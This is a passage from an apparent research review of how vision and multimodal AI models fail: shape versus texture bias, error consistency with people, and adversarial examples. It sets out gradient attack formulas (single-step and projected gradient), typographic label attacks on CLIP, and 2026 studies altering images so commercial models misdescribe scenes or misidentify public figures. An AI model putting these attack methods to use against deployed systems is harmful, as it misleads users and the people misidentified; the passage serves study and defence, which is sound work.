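Heinert and colleagues also separated the cues, but obtained nearly the opposite result. To remove texture, they used a process that spreads colour along edges but hardly across them, and ran it for 16,384 steps. To remove shape, they divided each picture into 32 irregular cells and filled each cell with a random piece of the same picture. ResNet-101 correctly classified 98.9% of the original pictures, 32.6% of those without texture and 84.8% of the scrambled ones. ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, correctly classified 83.8% of the pictures without texture and 96.9% of the scrambled ones.

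The two experiments used different photographs, networks and filters, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result. But whether a network relies more on shape or texture evidently depends on how a researcher removes each of them. Across 43 models, Heinert and colleagues' own measure of shape bias correlated strongly with the cue-conflict score, so that score reflects something that also appears in pictures without conflicting cues. The score was less useful for predicting how well a model would withstand image corruption, and models with a higher shape bias were not always more robust.

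The results of the original experiment still stand. On the conflict pictures, the networks mostly chose the texture, while people mostly chose the shape. These results don't show that networks ignore shape or that convolutional networks must prefer texture, and the training with repainted photographs had already ruled out the second claim. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, still list texture bias among the weaknesses of vision models trained on labels alone. This is reasonable if "bias" means a tendency that other training can change.

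Relying on texture is sometimes reasonable. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite images depended more on texture than networks trained on ordinary photographs did, and that networks trained on medical images often depended heavily on colour. Fields and housing estates look like textures from above, and colour can help a doctor identify a skin disease. A human-like preference for shape could make a classifier worse on such images.

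### Whether models and people make the same mistakes

Two viewers can have the same accuracy and the same shape bias but fail on different pictures. In their 2021 comparison, Geirhos and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which is the agreement between a model and a person beyond what chance would produce. If the person is right on a fraction $p_h$ of the pictures and the model on a fraction $p_m$, and their errors are independent, the expected share on which both are right or both are wrong is

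$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_h\,p_m + (1-p_h)(1-p_m).$$

With $c_{\text{obs}}$ for the share actually observed, error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 pictures right. If their mistakes were independent, they would share about 4 of them and agree on about 68 pictures. If they share 8 of their 20 mistakes, they agree on 76 pictures, and $\kappa = 0.08/0.32 = 0.25$. If they get the same 20 pictures wrong, $\kappa$ is 1.

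The researchers collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, blurred and noisy photographs, and the cue-conflict pictures. The table shows some of the models' average scores.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy on altered pictures | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, with extra data | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
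| Vision transformer, large | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| CLIP, a smaller version | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |

Accuracy improved greatly with more data. The large vision transformer did slightly better than people on average, and Noisy Student did much better. This is strong evidence against the prediction that scaling would not help, at least for noise, blur and similar distortions. However, people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, and Geirhos and colleagues say they might do better with more time.

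Error consistency improved much less. Of the two ResNet-50s, the one trained on over 900 million more images was nearly 12 points more accurate, but its error consistency was almost the same. Noisy Student, the most accurate model, had lower error consistency with people than an ordinary ResNet-50. In each of three designs of Google's Big Transfer model, all trained on the same 14 million images, the larger (wider) network had lower error consistency. CLIP had the highest error consistency of all 52 models, but it was still well below the level between one person and another.

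The averages combine two groups of image sets with different results. On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict pictures and blurred photographs, people were more accurate than most models, and more accurate models made more human-like mistakes. On sketches, the errors of CLIP and one hashtag-trained model were more like people's than like other models'. On the other 12 sets, where many models equalled or beat people, more accurate models did not agree with people any more than less accurate ones did.

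Shared training images seem to explain why the models resemble one another. On edge drawings, the error consistency between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two designs both trained on ImageNet, was 0.68. It was only 0.10 between an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on repainted photographs. Models may learn the same shortcuts from the same photographs, and these may not be the cues that people use.

CLIP's performance on the altered pictures apparently depended on both its architecture and its training method, not only on its data. A version with a ResNet-50 in place of the transformer did poorly on most of them, even though its training also matched images with text. Fang and colleagues, by contrast, attributed CLIP's robustness on new photographs almost entirely to its training images.

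### Whole shapes and unusual poses

A high shape bias doesn't show that a model recognises the whole object. A conflict picture of a cat keeps the outlines of the ears and paws as well as the body, so a model could answer "cat" from the ears alone. Shuffling the picture isn't a good test of whether viewers use whole shapes either. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy after the 3 by 3 shuffle because the remaining parts, textures and colours were usually enough. They didn't need the overall outline, but they could still have used it in the intact pictures.

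Silhouettes are a better test because they keep only the outline. In 2018 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues found that ImageNet-trained networks were far less accurate than people on silhouettes, and the gap was even larger for edge drawings. By 2021, models trained on much more data had narrowed both gaps. But even a silhouette contains distinctive parts, such as an elephant's trunk. To isolate whole shape, a test would have to keep all the parts of a silhouette and change only their arrangement.

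Unusual poses also make recognition harder, because they change the object's outline. A kettle seen from directly above is roughly a circle, so a strong preference for outlines might not help and could mislead. The 2021 comparison included pictures turned on their side or upside down, but rotating a flat picture doesn't change the shape of the outline or show a new side of the object.

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka and colleagues (2024) tested people and AI models on objects turned to odd angles. People recognised the objects very well when they had enough time. Leading image classifiers and versions of GPT-4 and Claude made many more errors, but Google's Gemini 1.5 also did well. Google has not published enough about Gemini's size and training data to identify the reason, but the result shows that deep networks can handle such poses.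 The study tested 2024 models, and image encoders have since reached 88% on ObjectNet's rotated objects.

When Ollikka and colleagues shortened the viewing time, people's accuracy fell to about the level of the networks, but people still made different mistakes from the networks. Human robustness to unusual poses therefore seems to depend on processing that takes longer than a brief glimpse. The Tübingen experiments prevented this processing to make the comparison with networks fair, so a model can match people in those experiments and still fall well short of someone who has a second or two to look.

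## Attacks with small, chosen perturbations

An adversarial example changes the classifier's answer but still looks to a person like the photograph it was made from, whereas silhouettes, shuffled squares and odd poses all look unusual. Larger models and more varied data have made less visible difference to this fault than to failures on those other images, although a 2025 study reports that robustness improves steadily with model size under milder attacks.

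### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a network give a wrong answer of their choosing. Write $x$ for the picture, with its $m$ brightness values scaled to run from 0 to 1, $r$ for the change, $f$ for the classifier and $l$ for the chosen wrong class. The problem is

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m .$$

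The norm $\|r\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it measures their total size, whereas the L-infinity norm measures only the largest change. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, but a standard optimisation method approximates the solution well.

The attack worked on every picture the team tried, for every network. AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average change was 0.0065 of the brightness range, or less than 2 steps on the 0–255 scale.

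Random noise as strong as the chosen changes causes almost no errors. The team showed this on MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of handwritten digits. For one network with two hidden layers, chosen changes averaging 0.065 of the range reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3, more than four times as strong as the chosen changes, caused errors on only 4.3% of the pictures.

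The altered pictures also fooled networks they had not been made for. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST. Changes computed for the first network, enlarged to 0.1 of the range, fooled the second on 43% of pictures, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. This property, called transfer, means that an attacker can succeed without knowing a model's parameters. It also suggests that the weakness isn't an accident of one training run.

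One of the networks in the 2013 paper had about a billion parameters, over 16 times as many as AlexNet, and had trained on about 10 million images from YouTube. The team fitted a car detector on top of it and found changes to images that made the detector miss cars. So size alone had not removed the fault. But the paper doesn't report how large the changes had to be for this network, so it doesn't show whether size had made attacks harder.

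### Measuring accuracy under attack

Later papers mostly fix a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed, and measure how many pictures the classifier still gets right. To find damaging changes within the budget, a tester uses the gradient of the loss $L$, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. For each brightness value in the picture, the gradient gives the rate at which $L$ would rise if that value rose slightly.

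Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a fast attack that uses the gradient once:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

Every value moves by the full budget $\varepsilon$, up if its slope is positive and down if it is negative. This would be the best possible attack if the slopes stayed the same throughout the budget. In a deep network they change along the way, so a single large step can miss the worst picture. The usual remedy is to take many small steps of size $\alpha$ and to recompute the gradient after each:

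$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big[x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y)\big)\Big].$$

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any value that has changed by more than the budget back to the nearest allowed value, and keeps all values within the valid brightness range. For example, a value might start at 100 on the 0–255 scale, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2. If its slope stays positive, it reaches 108 after four steps. The fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. If the slope then turns negative, the next step lowers the value to 106. Researchers call this procedure projected gradient descent, although here it increases the error.

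A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 unaltered photographs correctly. It might still classify 400 correctly under a single-step attack, 100 under an attack of fifty small steps, and 60 when that search is repeated from several random starting points. A tester would report a robust accuracy of 40%, 10% or 6%, depending on the attack. Only the last figure is close to the true value, and it is still an upper bound.

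Some models block gradient-based attacks without being robust. If a network's scores are so extreme that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, the attack has no direction to follow. It leaves the picture unchanged, and the model appears perfectly robust. An attack that tries random changes and checks how the scores change may still fool it. AutoAttack, the default test on RobustBench, therefore combines several different attacks and counts a photograph as correct only if the model withstands all of them.

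### Larger models without adversarial training

Ordinary ImageNet classifiers have almost no robust accuracy. RobustBench lists a standard ResNet-50 at 0% under the ImageNet budget of 4/255. More accurate classifiers of that time were probably no more robust. According to the line that Su and colleagues fitted in 2018, changes smaller than this budget were enough to fool NASNet, even though the attacks had to produce one particular wrong answer, which is harder than producing any wrong answer.

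CLIP might have been different, since it lost far less accuracy than earlier models on unusual photographs. But a zero-shot classifier gives an attacker the same kind of target. *Robust CLIP* (2024) sets out the procedure. The phrases for the classes are fixed, so the score of class $k$ depends only on the picture:

$$f_k(x) = \cos\big(\phi(x),\,\psi(t_k)\big),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the encoded picture and $\psi(t_k)$ the encoded phrase. An attacker can follow the slopes of these scores until the picture of a kettle lies closer to "a photo of a toaster" than to "a photo of a kettle".

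*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) credits a 2022 paper by Mao and colleagues as the first to study such attacks on large vision-language models. *Robust CLIP* cites that paper's conclusion that CLIP, like classifiers trained on labels, is not robust. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) still says that changes too small to see can alter CLIP's answers significantly. The three later papers all turn to adversarial training as the remedy. Training on 400 million varied images, which removed more than half of the errors on ObjectNet, therefore did not make CLIP comparably resistant to attack.

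In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) reach the same judgement about AI models in general, writing that scaling up training without adversarial training has brought "limited (if any)" improvements in robustness. They also quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who said in 2024 that his field had written "over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". His remark is too harsh on adversarial training, which gives image classifiers some protection, but it fairly describes undefended models. For these models, the prediction that scaling would not remove the fault has held so far.

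### Errors from written words

Learning from captions also gave CLIP a new weakness. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They called this a typographic attack. It requires pen and paper instead of gradients, and people can easily see and read the label but still recognise the apple.

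This probably happens because reading helps CLIP with its training task. Photographs of packages, shop signs and book covers often contain words from their captions, so a network that can read them matches pictures to captions more easily. Reading helps a classifier trained on numbered labels much less. Training on more captioned images of the same kind would further reinforce reading, so there is no obvious reason to expect a larger dataset to remove the fault. The 2025 comparison described earlier still found that text in the picture caused much more trouble for CLIP than for linear classifiers.

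Typographic errors fall outside the usual limits on perturbation size, because black ink on white paper changes the brightness of some pixels by almost the full range. They resemble the errors caused by misleading backgrounds in the Waterbirds test more than those caused by invisible perturbations, because with both text and backgrounds the model relies on a cue that usually goes with the right answer.

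### A study in which attacks fail more often on larger models

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, seem to contradict the pessimistic account. They tested 36 vision models that had trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their measure is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after the attack. Averaged over six kinds of attack, it fell steadily with the number of parameters $P$:

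$$\text{success rate} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10} P .$$

A tenfold increase in size adds 1 to the logarithm, so it lowers the success rate by 13.4 percentage points. Doubling the size lowers it by 4 points.

| Parameters | Success rate from the formula |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 47.5% |
| 100 million | 34.1% |
| 1 billion | 20.7% |
| 10 billion | 7.3% |
| 100 billion | −6.1% |

The last row is impossible, so the line has to bend before 35 billion parameters, where it would otherwise reach zero. The largest model in the study had about 3 billion parameters, so the formula is best read as a summary of models up to that size.

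The number of training images mattered much less than the number of parameters. Larger models tend to have larger training sets, so the group also fitted a formula with both quantities. In that fit, ten times as many parameters lower the attack success rate by 12.5 percentage points, and ten times as many images lower it by only 0.5. The most robust model, a version of DINOv2 with 1.1 billion parameters, had an attack success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million selected images. Two versions of SigLIP trained on about 155 times as many images were nearly as robust.

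Design and training can matter as much as a tenfold increase in size. A SwinV2 model with 198 million parameters had a success rate of 16.8%, about 13 points below what the formula gives for its size. The parameter counts also aren't all comparable, because those for CLIP models include the text encoder, which isn't used to encode the image. This doesn't overturn the trend, but the 36 models differ in so many ways that the slope doesn't show what enlarging a particular model would achieve.

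The main difficulty is the word "attack". The six categories are:

- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- two families of geometric masks, such as patterns of half-transparent circles, laid over the picture
- manipulations with objects from COCO, another image dataset
- the corruptions of ImageNet-C
- the paintings and other renditions of ImageNet-R

None of them uses the gradient of the model under test or searches for its worst case. The average therefore measures average-case error on changes that are mostly easy to see. The improvement with size agrees with the earlier evidence on distortions and renditions, but it provides no evidence about small, chosen perturbations. Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge this gap and list gradient-based attacks as future work that would test whether the trend holds.

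Even when the changes were visible, the models were less accurate than people. Six volunteers classified pictures from ten ImageNet classes through the most damaging mask, and their accuracy stayed above 93% at every strength. At the highest strength, the best models misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people got right. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on masked pictures came close to human accuracy, but the improvement did not carry over to masks in unfamiliar colours.

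### Multimodal models in 2026

The developers of multimodal models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 keep the parameters secret, so outsiders can't compute the gradients. Researchers test whether images altered to fool public models also fool the commercial ones. The commercial models are probably more vulnerable than these tests show, because someone with access to the parameters could search directly for changes that fool them.

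Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 such models in *One Attack to Fool Them All*. They altered each picture to make the model describe a different scene that they had chosen. An attack counted as a success if a language model judged the description of the altered picture similar enough to the description of the chosen scene. They ran the attack on six commercial models at three budgets.

| Model | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
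|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 64% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 40% | 63% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53% | 67% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 72% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 59% | 71% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25% | 67% | 79.7% |
| Average | 47.7% | 67.3% | 81.4% |

A budget of 16/255 is four times what RobustBench allows for ImageNet, and an attentive person may notice such changes. The results at 8/255 are more relevant because the fault is defined by changes people hardly see, and the attack still succeeded almost half the time at that budget. These success rates leave out some of the damage, because a wrong description counts as a failed attack if it doesn't match the chosen scene. When the six models answered questions about pictures altered at 16/255, their average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1%.

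The choice of attack matters as much here as for ordinary classifiers. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the seven attacks in the comparison had success rates between 1.8% and 77.2% against GPT-5.4. A tester who used only the two weakest would have concluded that the model was almost immune.

Weak attacks also make the progress of newer models look greater than it is. Nie and colleagues divided the 24 models into ten frontier commercial models and 14 other widely used ones. With an attack from 2025, the average success rate was 36.2% for the frontier models and 49.1% for the rest, a gap of about 13 points. With the strongest attack, the rates were 77.1% and 81.7%, a gap of less than 5 points. The gap narrows partly because higher rates leave less room for a difference, but it also shrinks on the logit scale, from 0.53 to 0.28.

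In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered photographs of ten public figures to make models misidentify them. They made nine versions of each photograph, with a different one of the other nine people as the target, and used a perturbation budget of 8/255. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 refuse to identify people in pictures, so the test covered four other models.

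| Model | Named the chosen wrong person | Did not name the right person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

Preventing a model from giving the right answer was much easier than making it give a particular wrong one. With 90 pictures, each figure has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, so the order of the models in the second column means little.

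Zhang and colleagues found that attacks on pictures with prominent text, such as medicine boxes, needed a larger budget of 32/255, and the models often mentioned the original text anyway. The ability to read made CLIP vulnerable to handwritten labels, but here it gives some protection because the words remain legible. The researchers also admit that even changes of 4/255 or 8/255 can leave visible traces in high-resolution pictures. They still expect the basic vulnerability to last, since new attacks have quickly broken most proposed defences and the others cover only a narrow set of attacks.

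These experiments are a limited test of scaling vision. A large multimodal model may have a small image encoder, as the largest Qwen3-VL model does. If an attack changes what the encoder passes on, a larger language component receives the same wrong information. Companies say little about the size of the encoders in their commercial models, so the attacks' success rates can't be plotted against encoder size.

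### More reasoning at answer time

A model can also use more computation after training, by reasoning for longer before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues, who proposed this as a way to make scale help against attacks, tested a version of OpenAI's o1 that accepts pictures. They gave it the class names and varied how long it reasoned about three sets of pictures: ImageNet-A, Attack-Bard, and the unaltered originals of Attack-Bard. Other researchers had altered the Attack-Bard pictures to mislead Google's Bard, with a budget of 16/255. The altered pictures had also fooled GPT-4V, OpenAI's earlier vision model, 45% of the time.

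More reasoning consistently raised o1's accuracy on the altered pictures. It also raised accuracy on the unaltered ones, so part of the gain may come from better classification in general. Evidence of resistance to attack specifically would require the gap between the two sets to narrow. The altered pictures were a fixed set not adapted to o1, and Zaremba and colleagues leave stronger attacks on images to later research. The evidence from text was broader. In many of the text tests, including some with attacks adapted to the model, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as reasoning grew longer.

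Nie and colleagues ran a harder test for pictures, attacking GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning, from none to extra high. The attack's success rate did not fall consistently with more reasoning on either model. On GPT-5.5 it rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high effort, and in one case the attack failed when the model answered directly but succeeded when it reasoned first. The lack of a clear benefit from reasoning is a more reliable result than the 6-point rise, which may be chance. If each level used about 100 pictures, as the round percentages suggest, a difference of that size is within the usual variation.

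The difference between the two studies probably has several causes. Attack-Bard dates from 2023, and its pictures were made to fool another model, so o1 may have received only partly damaged information, from which careful reasoning could still recover the right class. The 2026 attack alters the picture so that the model takes in a complete and coherent scene that is wrong. If the model starts from a consistent description of a market, little in that description indicates that the photograph shows something else.

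In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found that longer reasoning consistently made language models less robust when attackers had access to the intermediate steps. They did not test images, but their result suggests that longer reasoning is not a defence in every setting.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that extra computation at answer time helps more when the attacked input stays close to what the model has learned to handle, which would explain most of these findings. In its experiments, which included attacks on images using the model's own gradients, models that were already robust, for example through adversarial training, gained most from extra computation. Less robust models gained when a smaller perturbation budget kept the altered images closer to the training data. On this account, longer reasoning can extend a vision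 model's existing robustness but can't replace the training that produces it.

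## Theory: why small perturbations work and what removing them would cost

Attacks that make small changes to an image fool undefended models ranging from small digit classifiers to the largest commercial systems, but experiments alone can't show whether a still larger model would resist them. That depends on why the changes work. Theorists have offered several explanations since 2014, and they disagree about whether more data or more parameters should help.

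### Many tiny changes that add up

The explanation from Goodfellow and colleagues starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each brightness value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. Each weight is also the slope for its value, so the single-step attack with budget $\varepsilon$ can raise the score to

$$\sum_i w_i x_i + \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| .$$

With $n$ values and an average absolute weight of $m$, the score changes by $\varepsilon m n$. For a photograph with 150,528 values, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a budget $\varepsilon$ of 1/255, the change is about 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds of "toaster" against "kettle", adding 5.9 multiplies those odds by about 366, which raises the probability of "toaster" from 1% to 79%.

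Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are about equally large, random changes typically shift the score by only 0.015, nearly 400 times less. This is why even much stronger random noise does little harm.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the popular designs behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. Making such a network larger would not change that. When they averaged the answers of twelve networks, an attack on the whole group still caused errors on 91.1% of handwritten digits. They still thought deep networks could resist such attacks in principle, because one with enough units can represent a function that stays flat around every training picture, which a linear classifier cannot do. However, ordinary training does not push it to learn one.

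Many modern networks are made of a huge number of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a picture and its adversarial version lie on different pieces. The network was even less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This refutes the strict version of the linear account, but many small effects can still add up if the slopes mostly keep their signs from one piece to the next.

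Work on untrained networks also suggests that size alone does not protect against adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a gradient step finds adversarial examples in fully connected networks with random weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that they exist in random convolutional networks of any width. Both proofs cover only random networks, so they do not establish whether training can remove adversarial examples.

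### Patterns that people don't notice

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute the weakness to the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if $y f(x)$ is positive on average. It is robust if $y f(x)$ stays positive on average after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each picture. They call useful features that fail this second condition non-robust. An example might be a faint pixel pattern that really does occur more often in pictures of cats than of dogs.

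To test whether such features exist, the team built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They took a picture, for example of a dog, and chose another class, such as "cat".
2. They altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat.
3. They added the picture to the new training set with the label "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

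| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking. If every dog carries the label "cat", a network that learned from what people can see would call ordinary dogs cats and score below the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. The network scored 43.7%, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also help to identify ordinary pictures.

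If that is right, more photographs of the same kind won't help. A larger training set would weaken accidental patterns, but a pattern that really distinguishes cats from dogs would appear in the new photographs too, and the network would learn it better. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability will remain unless training explicitly discourages the network from using such patterns.

They also produced a fairly robust network by changing only the training data. They rebuilt the pictures so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network remained informative, then trained a network on them in the ordinary way. A different collection of images could therefore remove the brittleness in principle, but CLIP's 400 million varied pictures evidently did not.

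Non-robust features are probably not the whole explanation. Ilyas and colleagues mention adversarial examples that another researcher constructed without using them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a network cannot learn good general representations from non-robust features alone, as it should be able to if they were as useful as ordinary image features. Neither the existence of adversarial bugs nor this second objection accounts for the 43.7% result.

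### When robustness costs accuracy

Su and colleagues had compared 18 classifiers and suspected that accuracy and robustness conflict. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that they do in an artificial problem. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time, and $d$ weak features. Each weak feature is random noise of size 1 with a tiny shift $\eta$ towards the label.

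A classifier that averages 10,000 weak features, each with a shift of 0.03, is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can turn each shift from +0.03 to −0.03, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 is too small to flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

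No classifier can have the best of both. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$, any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

For $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19. A classifier with 96% accuracy can therefore have at most 76% accuracy under attack, and one with 99% accuracy can have at most 19%. The limit holds even with infinite data and a network of any size.

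The proof is sound, but its relevance to photographs depends on how closely they resemble the artificial problem, in which the classes overlap on the only feature that survives an attack. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if the classes are far enough apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust within a corresponding radius. People can still name nearly all photographs after a small alteration, so natural images are plausibly separated in this way. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore brittle features. But in the study by Shankar and colleagues, the best human labeller was more accurate than every model tested.

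Training may not find a robust classifier even when one exists. Ilyas and colleagues describe a problem in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces one that is accurate and fragile. Only adversarial training finds the robust one.

Even in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training produces a classifier that is 95% accurate with or without an attack. This classifier meets the standard set out earlier, that a model should keep nearly all its accuracy under attack. The conflict between accuracy and robustness would limit how accurate robust models can be, but it would not make them impossible.

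### How much more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from a different artificial problem. Each of the two classes is a cloud of points around a centre, and the centres are opposite each other. The learner has to estimate the centres' positions from noisy examples.

An invented case shows why robustness takes more examples than accuracy. Suppose the centre of each class has 150,528 values, each +1 or −1, and each example is its class's centre plus random noise of size 10 in every value. A learner that uses a single labelled example as its weights will classify more than 99.9% of new examples correctly, because the noise cancels out in the sum. But the noise also makes the weights large. Their average absolute value is about 8, while each value in a typical example adds only about 1 to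 the margin by which the learner classifies it correctly. By the linear account, an attacker can erase that margin by changing each value by 0.125. If the learner averages 100 examples, the noise in the weights shrinks to 1, and the attacker has to change each value by about 0.86.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can avoid this cost. Where one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, the number needed for robustness is roughly proportional to

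$$\varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d},$$

where $d$ is the number of values per example. The square root is 55 for CIFAR-10 pictures and 388 for ImageNet pictures at the usual size. These are not forecasts of how much more data real networks need, because the formula leaves out unknown constants and photographs do not form two round clouds.

In this problem, plain averaging becomes robust with enough examples, even without adversarial training, which is the opposite of what non-robust features imply. CLIP was still vulnerable after training on 400 million images. This suggests that the result does not carry over to photographs, or that robustness on photographs requires much more data.

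The evidence is stronger for adversarially trained networks. Schmidt and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 that resisted attack on almost all the training pictures but only 47% of the test pictures. Its ordinary test accuracy was about 87%, so the failure to generalise was mainly in robustness. On a set of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses how much the amount of training data matters.

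The number of training examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. If every pixel is either black or white, a network can round each value to the nearer of the two, which undoes any small change. Schmidt and colleagues prove that robustness then requires no more examples than ordinary accuracy. Adding a rounding step greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

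Much of the extra data may not need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split a robust model's error into two parts, one for wrong answers and one for answers that change when the input changes slightly. Researchers can measure and reduce the second part without labels, which makes the need for extra data much easier to meet because unlabelled photographs are plentiful.

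### How many more parameters

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) asked how large a model must be to fit its training data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most the output can change per unit change in the input. If $L$ is small, a tiny change to the input can't change the model's answer unless its scores for the two answers were already close.

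For $n$ training examples of dimension $d$ and a model with $p$ parameters, they prove that, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

$$L \ge \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

About $n$ parameters are enough to fit the data, but then $L$ is at least around $\sqrt{d}$. Keeping $L$ small takes about $nd$ parameters.

The theorem has three main conditions. The parameters must not be astronomically large, and small changes in them must have limited effects on the output. The labels must contain some noise, as when a photograph of a strawberry and an apple has only one label, and the model must fit the training labels so closely that it memorises some of that noise. The data must satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of the data.

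The proof is a counting argument. Because a smooth function is nearly constant over most of the data, the chance that a function chosen in advance fits all $n$ noisy labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions. For a reasonable chance that at least one of them fits, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the formula above.

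Bubeck and Sellke then made what they call a "highly speculative" estimate for ImageNet. They assumed that a photograph's effective dimension, or number of degrees of freedom, is about a hundredth of its number of brightness values, because neighbouring pixels are so alike. They concluded that robust ImageNet models would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers had already trained for robustness on ImageNet had 0.1 to 1 billion.

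The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. They counted all 14 million images in the full ImageNet collection, while most ImageNet classifiers train on 1.28 million. They also cite a measured effective dimension of about 40.

| Training images | Effective dimension 40 | Effective dimension 2,000 | All 150,528 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 51 million | 2.6 billion | 193 billion |
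| 14 million | 560 million | 28 billion | 2.1 trillion |

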